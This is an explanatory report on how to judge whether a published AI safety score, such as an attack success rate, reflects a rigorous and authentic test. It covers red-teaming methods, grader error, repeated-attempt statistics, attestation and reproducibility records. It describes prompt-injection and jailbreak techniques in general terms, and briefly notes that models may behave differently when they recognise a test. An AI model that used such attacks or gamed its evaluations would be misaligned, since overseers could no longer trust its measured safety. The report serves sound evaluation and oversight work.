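# How to tell whether a reported AI safety score reflects a rigorous test

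## What a stored safety score claims

A safety score is a number or grade that summarises how an AI system behaved in a safety test. Developers, the companies that build AI models, publish these scores when they release a model, and cloud providers, security firms and nonprofits publish them too. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, has often had no part in the test. It finds the score on a web page or in a purchasing file, sometimes as a single line, and has to decide how much to rely on it. That depends on who ran which test on which system, when and how.

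### How a test turns into a number

Many safety scores come from red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Microsoft says in the notes to its own safety-testing service that the term once meant systematic attacks on computer security and now covers many kinds of probing of AI systems. A tester might ask a chatbot outright for help with a crime, or make the same request as part of a story. If the system is an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the tester might use prompt injection, such as hiding a command in a web page that the agent will read.

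A person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the answer contains a certain phrase) or another AI model then judges whether each attempt worked. Microsoft's service uses one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the attacks and another to label the answers. When Microsoft compared the model's labels with those of human reviewers, the labels mostly came close on sexual and self-harm content. They agreed less often on violence and hateful content, partly because the reviewers and the model followed different guidelines.

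The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the grader counted as successes, so a low rate is good. Some testers count goals instead of attacks, and treat a goal as lost if any one of several attacks on it worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming traditionally produced a description of a system's weaknesses. Using it to produce rates for ranking systems is newer.

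### Where scores sit, and who relies on them

The most detailed scores tend to appear in the reports that developers publish with a new model, usually called "model cards" or "system cards". Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has dozens of pages of results, many listed with the number of attempts and the safeguards in force. Anthropic ran the tests on its own model, sometimes using attacks or tools from an outside firm, Gray Swan.

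Safety scores also appear in model catalogues, which are online shops where customers compare and rent models. The company that runs the catalogue may do the testing itself. Microsoft ranks models in its Foundry catalogue by attack success rate. In *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Liu (2025) presented the ranking as a way to help developers, compliance teams and governance staff, especially in fields such as healthcare and finance. Microsoft is more cautious in the notes to its testing service. It has not evaluated the models that other companies sell through the catalogue, and it tells customers to run their own safety tests on any model they choose, whoever sells it.

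Other catalogues give only grades. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) introduced letter grades from A to F for more than 40 models and said security teams could put the grades in a risk register "without running your own time-consuming and costly tests". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, produces the grades with the companies Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma, according to its *RiskRubric Overview* (2025). Each grade combines red-teaming results with a review of the developer's published documents and the model's reputation, so two models with the same grade may have performed quite differently under attack.

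The "trust pages" where software sellers display their security credentials can omit the score. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that requires red-teaming every quarter. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, a certified company receives an audit report with the test results, a certificate, and a badge for its website footer or sales material. Since June 2026, certified companies can also show the badge in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of cloud and AI providers (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A buyer who sees only the badge learns that a test took place and that the company passed.

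Finally, procurement files can contain safety scores. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies to request model, system or data cards when they buy a language model. The memorandum is about truthfulness and political neutrality, but the cards often include the developer's benchmark scores. According to the memorandum, agencies get less information when they buy through a reseller. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards and relies on scores from the companies that benefit from them.

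Some scores come from testers other than the developer. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI reported on four developers' models under identical conditions and expressed the results as the price of breaking a model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. Readers need to know who reported a score, so *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, labels each one as coming from the developer, a third party or both together. It also flags scores that only the developer has reported.

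### One catalogue entry, five claims

Here is an invented entry, of the kind a deployer might find beside a model's name in a catalogue:

> Attack success rate 2%, tested by vendor V, March 2026

Vendor V is a testing vendor, a company paid to test AI systems for safety or security. Anyone who relies on the entry when choosing the model accepts five claims together:

1. Vendor V ran the stated test and got this result.
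2. V ran it on this version of the model, in this configuration.
3. The test was demanding.
4. V was free to report a bad result.
5. The result still holds.

The entry records only that V ran a test and got 2%, and readers usually have to take even that on trust. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems in use, examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them cryptographically signed its results. A deployer who receives a score from such a service has no technical way to tell whether someone changed it on the way.

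Configuration can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests for coding agents, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 2.09% to 17.44%, depending on whether the model reasoned at length before acting and whether probes (software that screens what the model reads) were on. An entry that lists only "2%" and the model's name could describe the best of those four configurations while the deployer runs the worst.

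Outsiders have a harder time judging how demanding the test was, because very different amounts of attacker effort can produce the same percentage. On a benchmark built from Gray Swan's attacks, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned at length without the probes, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. V's 2% might be a rate per attempt or a rate per scenario, and a deployer who expects persistent attackers would want to know which.

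V's freedom to publish also matters. If V's contract lets the customer withhold an embarrassing result, the scores that reach catalogues will be the flattering ones, even if V measured them all correctly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

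The date in the entry also matters, because a score from March 2026 may describe a model that has since changed, measured with a test that its own maker no longer uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when assessed can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had been scoring near the maximum for several releases. It also notes that some results for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it has since updated the evaluations.

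### Authentic and rigorous

A score is authentic if it was produced as stated and nobody has altered it. It is rigorous if the test was hard enough, and the testers free enough to report what they found, for the score to be evidence about safety. Either property can exist without the other. For example, if a clerk records the result of a rigorous test under the wrong model, the score is no longer authentic, even though the test was rigorous.

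An authentic score can also have a name that overstates what was tested, which is easier to overlook. Microsoft's catalogue ranks models for safety using HarmBench, a public collection of prompts that ask for harmful things. Microsoft's documentation says that it sends those prompts to each model directly, with no attack strategies and with the catalogue's content filters switched off. Yet the result is called "attack success rate", and the documentation says a low value indicates robustness against attacks. The numbers appear authentic, and it is useful to know how often a model complies with a plain harmful request, but a model that refuses the plain request may still comply with a disguised one. The score may also make a model look less safe than it is for customers who leave the filters on, since they may get fewer harmful answers. Microsoft says that such benchmarks can overestimate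 or underestimate safety in real use.

Work on verifying scores deals mostly with whether they are authentic. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that outsiders must take developers' evaluations at face value. It lists what a user must be able to confirm: that the model was run on the benchmark in question, that it reached the stated level, and that the same model is in use later. A score could meet all of these conditions even if the test was trivially easy.

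### Two meanings of "attestation"

Documents supporting a score often use the word "attestation", which means different things to auditors and computer engineers. An auditor's attestation is a signed professional conclusion, based on a person's judgement of the evidence, that a claim or set of controls meets stated criteria. Fin uses the word this way in its guide, where it promises an audit report with "third-party attestation".

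In engineering, attestation is a way for a distant user to check which software a machine is running. A secure chip measures the loaded software and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody can extract, and the user checks the signature. The process involves no judgement. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used such a chip to link a fingerprint of a model, a fingerprint of a test and the test's result. In one trial, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on a public set of chatbot messages, fewer than 2% of which were attempts to get round the model's restrictions. The trial was meant to show that the method works, so it didn't need a hard test, but the chip would have signed a 2.4% result from a hard test in the same way.

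*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes using the same technique when AI models score funding applications, states this limit explicitly. The signature proves only that the approved model ran with the approved scoring rules, which may themselves be flawed. By contrast, an auditor can examine whether a test was hard enough, if the criteria call for it.

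From here on, this report calls the auditor's signed conclusion an *audit opinion* and the processor's signed statement *remote attestation*. Other writers use "attestation" more broadly. South and colleagues apply it to a bundle of mathematical proofs about a model's outputs, and *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) applies it to the grader's recorded verdict on a model's response. When a seller's document offers an "attestation" without further detail, the reader needs to know who or what signed it and which statement the signature covers.

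### From "refuses 94%" to "safe enough"

An authentic score from a rigorous test still does not settle whether to use the model. "The model refuses 94% of the prompts" is a descriptive claim about a test result, whereas "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable and to whom. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer a rule for distinguishing the two in research papers. A claim counts as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a safety threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. The same 94% can therefore be descriptive in one paper and normative in another. The researchers also find that developers who publish such figures typically withhold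 the prompts and the reasons for the threshold, which readers would need to judge whether the score supports the normative claim.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a claim about how a system will fare against attacks nobody has tried yet as an inference, which holds only if the attacks in the test resemble the ones to come. The test's definition of failure must also make sense. Their deliberately silly example is a test that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", which one could measure with perfect precision and still learn nothing about safety.

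In practice, people take these steps quickly. Anthropic's system card reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, extended that result to the whole problem. A deployer takes a similar step when an employee copies "attack success rate 2%" into a risk register and writes "acceptable" beside it. Vendor V reported the percentage, but the deployer judged that 2% is low enough for this use, with these customers and this data.

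## How testing choices change the number

Two teams can honestly report very different rates for the same model. Chu and colleagues sent 160 undisguised prompts to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, once each, and reported that 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same undisguised prompts to the same model, but took 50 answers to each and raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They counted a prompt as successful if any of its 50 answers was harmful, and got 83%. The two teams' graders were not identical, but Chouldechova and colleagues expected them to agree on most answers.

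### What the rate measures

Suppose a tester starts with $n$ harmful goals, written as prompts $P_1$ to $P_n$. The tester turns each prompt into an attack $\tau(P_i)$ and sends it to a system $L$ in configuration $\varphi$, which covers the temperature, the system prompt and similar settings. A grader $J$ then returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is

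$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\varphi)\big)$$

If a goal counts as lost once any of $K$ attempts works, the rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k=1,\dots,K} J\big(L_k(\tau(P_i);\varphi)\big)$$

where $L_k$ is the system's $k$-th answer. The tester chooses everything on the right-hand side. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

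They treat the reported rate as an estimate of the underlying probability that an attack succeeds, given a population of goals, a kind of attacker and a definition of harm. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each test measures its own probability accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't make the comparison meaningful.

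### Which goals, and how strong the attacks

Some prompts that tests label harmful are harmless. Chu and colleagues included "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" among their 160 prompts and counted an answer as a breach of the developers' usage policies. In some of their categories, undisguised prompts succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activity with OpenAI's policy at the time and found one that would clearly have broken the policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly allowed.

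The mix of goals affects the score even when each goal is defensible. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted 876 prompts from two public benchmarks into categories by keyword. Requests for copyrighted text made up about an eighth of the set and had the highest compliance rate of any category, 45.9%. A tester who regards copyright as a legal matter and drops those prompts would report a much lower overall compliance rate. Comparing categories within one test is also unreliable because nobody has matched their difficulty, so prompts on one risk may be easier to refuse than prompts on another.

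A test can use a fixed list of attacks or an attacker that adapts to the model's responses. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can give a false sense of security, since a model may withstand known attacks and fall to new ones. Its coding test therefore used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its attempts. Shade had trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 5, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 might have done better. In the test of general computer use, Shade trained directly against the test cases. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact set-up they face, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

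The origin of the attacks can also bias a comparison. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. Participants had developed some of them against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic says that model's results are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

### How many attempts

If each attempt on a goal independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. With a hundred attempts, the chance rises to about 87%.

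Real attempts are not independent, and their chances of success differ. When some goals are harder than others, putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts. For example, a 2% average could come from 98 goals on which attempts never succeed and two on which they always do, and ten attempts per goal would still produce 2%. An attacker who learns from each refusal has the opposite effect, because the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first.

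In published results, the first effect seems to be stronger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. In the coding test of Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. A reader therefore can't calculate the ten-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate, so the tester has to measure both.

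Comparing a success rate from one attempt with a rate from many attempts has misled researchers. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which only varies the model's sampling settings, succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds a machine-optimised string of characters to the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the paper that GCG got one answer per goal, while the new attack got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

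They then ran the comparison that the paper lacked, taking 49 answers to each of 100 prompts at each of the 49 settings. The single-answer success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because many goals that had almost no chance of success gained a small one. Repetition alone was a strong attack. On Llama 2 7B Chat, asking the same undisguised question 50 times reached 83%, against 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's restrictions) that Chu and colleagues tested.

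### Which grader

Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. With one attempt per goal, the expected reported rate is

$$r = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a grader catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs. A model that fails 10% of the time will have a reported failure rate of 6.9% (6% from failures caught plus 0.9% from safe outputs wrongly flagged). A model that fails only 1% of the time will have a reported rate of about 1.6%, which makes it look less safe than it is. The true failure rates differ by a factor of ten, but the reported rates differ by a factor of little more than four.

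Anyone who knows $t$ and $f$ can reverse the calculation, provided that $t$ is larger than $f$:

$$\alpha = \frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that also covers the uncertainty in $t$ and $f$, which testers must estimate by having people label a sample of answers. In one of the paper's examples, the grader is right on 90% of one kind of answer and 70% of the other, and testers need about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

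In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured how much graders differ on the same answers. Gao gave 596 answers that people had already labelled to a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark and to three small general-purpose models. People had labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Grader | Harmful answers caught | Flags that were correct | Rate it would report |
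|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The bottom rows probably exaggerate the problem for a professional test, because Gao used small free models, did not tune their instructions and left the leading commercial models for later work. Gao's other finding is more worrying for a buyer. Putting one sentence of refusal before the harmful text reversed between 39% and 88% of the general models' correct verdicts, but almost none of the classifier's. A model that apologises and then complies could therefore pass as safe when a general model is the judge.

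Automated graders also do worse on answers from attacked models than on the tidy examples their makers use to validate them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, four well-known graders did only slightly better than chance on average. People labeled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals. This result therefore covers the contested cases, and accuracy over all answers would be higher.

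False alarms accumulate with repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, 50 attempts per goal would give a perfectly safe model an attack success rate of about 40%. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect in one comparison, where an attack that tries many variations had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once they corrected for false alarms.

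A grader's errors can differ from model to model, so using the same grader for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. If the grader tends to miss failures in one system and raise false alarms on the other, it can report failure rates of 46% and 60%. They also cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based grader put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify any correction they share between models, since a shared correction can itself create a false ranking.

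One way to handle an unreliable grader is to publish several figures. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, first gives a lower bound that counts only the violations software could verify. It then adds the cases that only an AI grader flagged, and gives a corrected estimate as a further check.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reported that a researcher had shared supposedly dangerous output attributed to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic answered that some of it had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. A researcher and a developer who define harm differently will calculate different rates from the same transcripts, even if neither makes an error.

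### Which system prompt and safeguards

Deployers rarely use a model on its own. Products add a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) and often software that screens inputs or outputs. Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, for instance, uses the system prompt from its Claude Code product without any additional safeguards. The test doesn't cover a coding tool that another company builds on the same model with its own prompt.

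In the browser test of Opus 5, 3.70% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned at length without safeguards, and none succeeded with "auto mode" on, which screens incoming content and blocks risky actions. Neither figure applies to Claude Cowork customers who leave auto mode off, because Cowork always screens incoming content and Anthropic did not test screening alone.

The score also depends on the task. VentureBeat took figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 from a single system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A seller could truthfully report either 0% or 78.6% for the same model.

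### Which run, and how much is chance

Even with everything else fixed, a second run can give a different result. Larsen ran 876 prompts on four models of modest size, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed category at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. At temperature zero, where a model should in principle give the same answer each time, 5% to 12% still changed, partly because the grader was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict on its prompt 92.5% of the time. The copyright prompts accounted for much of the instability. The total rate should move less than these figures suggest, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

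A confidence interval shows how much a rate could owe to the luck of the sample. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If vendor V's 2% means 2 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%. With 20 successes in 1,000, it runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. The catalogue entry would look the same in both cases. Small differences between published rates can be pure noise. In the computer-use test without extended reasoning, Anthropic's safeguards appeared to raise the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 0.39% to 0.43%, and the whole difference was one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

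The interval assumes that the tester reports the result whatever it is. Suppose a model truly fails 5% of the time, and a tester runs five separate tests of 100 fresh prompts each and publishes the best result. There is about a 47% chance that at least one test shows a failure rate of 2% or lower, and the tester could publish that figure without falsifying anything. Researchers promoting a new attack have an incentive to report high failure rates instead, and some try many prompt templates and report only the one that worked best.

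VentureBeat compared documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, with multi-attempt rates for three of them. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on one kind of task and against known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. The comparison shows that disclosure is selective, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a company ran a test and withheld the result or never ran it.

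### What a zero is worth

A system that shows no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. By this calculation, known as the rule of three, a test with no failures in $n$ trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$.

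For the 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios is safer than dividing by all 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts on each scenario are hardly independent. Using attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%.

The rule covers only more trials of the same kind. It would put the limit at 0.05% after 6,000 failed attacks, but Willison (2026) warned that one such run of prompt-injection attempts guaranteed nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The grader also has to be able to detect failures. The browser test did this well by using a program to check whether each injection had worked. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI grader for agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure.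 The paper argues that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a grader sets no upper limit on the true rate until people have checked a sample themselves.

### Would a standard benchmark solve this?

Testers who run a standard benchmark as published use the same goals, grader and number of attempts, which removes many of the choices described above. Large gaps between models on a shared test are informative. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A tenfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic tested its own model without extra safeguards and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. That difference would, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

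Even when every model is tested with the same procedure, graders can make more errors on some models than on others. Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely that two common graders often misclassified as harmful, though they rarely made this error with other models. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Public test questions can also end up in training data. A model that has learned to refuse a benchmark's exact prompts will score well on them whether or not it refuses similar requests. Developers can lose track of what went into training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first said that, of the questions in the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1, the company had trained the model only on the public training set. A correction the same month said that the training data also included the public test questions. The scores in the corrected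 card came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on, so the leak did not affect them directly. ARC-AGI-1 measures ability rather than safety, but the same accident could happen with a public list of harmful prompts.

Readers usually cannot check whether a model's training data overlapped with the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed this overlap. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding a benchmark result once measured contamination reaches 0.40, but only someone with access to the evidence could apply that rule.

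A developer can tune a model to a benchmark even if the model never saw a question from it, by scoring every trial version on the benchmark and releasing the one that does best. An outsider would need the developer's training records to prove that this happened. Anthropic kept the 129 browser scenarios out of training, which guards against leaked questions, but outsiders cannot rerun the test because it is internal.

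## What must be recorded so that a test can be repeated

An outsider who can't run a company's internal test may still be able to check part of the result, for example by regrading the model's answers if the tester saved them. People who call a test "reproducible" can mean that someone else could recompute the score from saved answers, re-run the same test on the same model, or reach the same conclusion with a new test. These checks need different records and catch different mistakes.

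### Recomputing, re-running and testing afresh

Recomputing a score catches arithmetic errors, cases that the tester dropped without saying so, and poor grading. Even the last step of a calculation can go wrong. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, the programs started from the same total error but reported 5.47 and 8.79, because one averaged it over word fragments and the other over whole words. A checker with the saved data and the formula can find such a discrepancy quickly, but can't tell whether the answers came from the model named in the record.

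Re-running the test does check that, if the checker has access to the same model, but it requires a far more detailed record. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because the testers used different evaluation software. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are even harder to re-run, because one different reply changes the rest of the conversation. The checker needs the attacking program itself, with its settings and budget. Once a developer withdraws a version of a hosted model, outsiders can no longer re-run any test on it and have only the saved answers.

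A fresh test examines the same claim with new prompts, and often a new grader, and can show that a repeatable result was misleading. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case from a test of virology troubleshooting, where a high score is a warning sign. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to select every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who re-ran OpenAI's version would probably have found no difference again.

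| Record | To recompute | To re-run | To test afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer and the grader's verdict on it | Yes | For comparison | No |
| Prompts | If grading again | Yes | A description is enough |
| Attack code | No | Yes | A description is enough |
| Grader and its instructions | If grading again | Yes | The definition of failure is enough |
| Model version, provider, system prompt, safeguards and settings | No | Yes | Yes |
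| Number of attempts and the rule for combining them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The claim, and the result that would refute it | No | No | Yes |

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union agree on much of what testers must record. Testers should keep full logs of what the model and the grader received and produced, together with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also record the provider, because two companies that host the same model may compress it differently or let it read different amounts of text. They should label each log as a debugging, development or final run. If the labels are honest, a reviewer can see how many runs preceded the published one. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, so testers who attack models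 must also record the attack code.

### How close two results should be

If a checker recounts saved verdicts, the score should match exactly. A re-run seldom will, because models vary their answers even at temperature zero, partly owing to the way a provider's servers group requests. The usual test for two rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, each from $n$ attempts, is

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

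where $\bar p$ is their average. If nothing had changed between the runs, $z$ would lie beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Suppose vendor V's 2% stands for 20 successes in 1,000 attempts. A re-run of the same size could then produce anything from 10 to 34 successes without clearly contradicting V. If the 2% stands for 2 successes in 100, even 8 successes in a re-run would not settle the matter.

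The formula treats the attempts as independent draws from a large pool. A re-run that uses the same prompts should vary less, because the mix of easy and hard goals stays fixed, so the formula tolerates larger differences between the scores than it should. The comparison is even more lenient when the re-run is small, because the results of a few attempts are consistent with almost any score. A checker should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and make enough attempts to detect it.

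Two totals can also match when the answers behind them differ. Batzner and colleagues re-ran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the scores, answer by answer, with those published by HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, and they attributed the differences to random variation. On a reasoning test, the published answers from one family of models were empty and had scored zero, while the re-run produced real answers with low scores. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-handling software had reordered the list the test drew from. Someone who compared only totals could easily have missed both causes.

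When a test is repeated with new questions, the conclusion should hold even if the score changes. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. It describes the interval as the range to expect from a different set of similar questions. The interval is slightly too narrow for that, because the new set has its own sampling error, and about one repeat in six would fall outside it. To judge whether the conclusion held, a reader also needs to know which result would have changed it.

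### Shared formats for results

Checking is slow work if every tester stores results differently. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats among the results they collected and designed a common one, called Every Eval Ever. They also wrote programs that convert the logs of three widely used testing tools. Each record describes one run, in five blocks:

- the source of the result, including whether the developer or a third party ran the test
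- the model, and the service or software through which the tester reached it
- the settings
- the scores, with a note on whether high or low is good
- the individual prompts and answers, which are optional

*Evaluation Cards* makes few fields compulsory. A record must include details of the source and the testing software, and must name the evaluation and the dataset. The test date and the list of questions used are optional. Batzner and colleagues deliberately kept the minimum low so that the database could include older, incomplete results. When two published scores conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

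A record can therefore be valid but fall far short of what is needed to repeat the test. Averaged across the 31 formats, all the records named the model, but only 30% gave the number of samples, 27% the platform that ran the model and 23% the temperature. When every result is counted equally instead, 98% lacked the platform. The database draws on leaderboards, papers and logs of all kinds, so these figures describe how AI tests in general are reported, not safety tests in particular.

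### The STREAM standard

Most readers never see a log and have to rely on the developer's model report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 items that such a report should cover when it presents a benchmark on chemical or biological weapons risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, research, civil society and AI companies.

| Part of the standard | Items to report |
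|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The capability and the threat that the test concerns; the scores that would show the capability to be present or absent; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; the origin of the answer key and any checks on it. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For a model as grader: which model, its instructions and process, and any comparison with people or another grader |
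| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards in force and any attempts to get round them; the techniques used to bring out the model's full ability |
| Model performance (3) | Summary figures such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | If people took the test: who they were and how the testers recruited them, how they scored and how their test differed, and how the testers drew out their best performance. If not: the reason, and another point of comparison |
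| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and its evidence; findings that would have overturned it, and whether the developer registered them beforehand; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for studying the results before release; notable disagreements |

Each item has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version worth a whole point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and a full point also requires the number of runs. For the example question, a developer can black out dangerous details and still earn the half point, but earns the full point only by stating whether the example is typical. Developers get credit only for what appears in the report itself, so they get none for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

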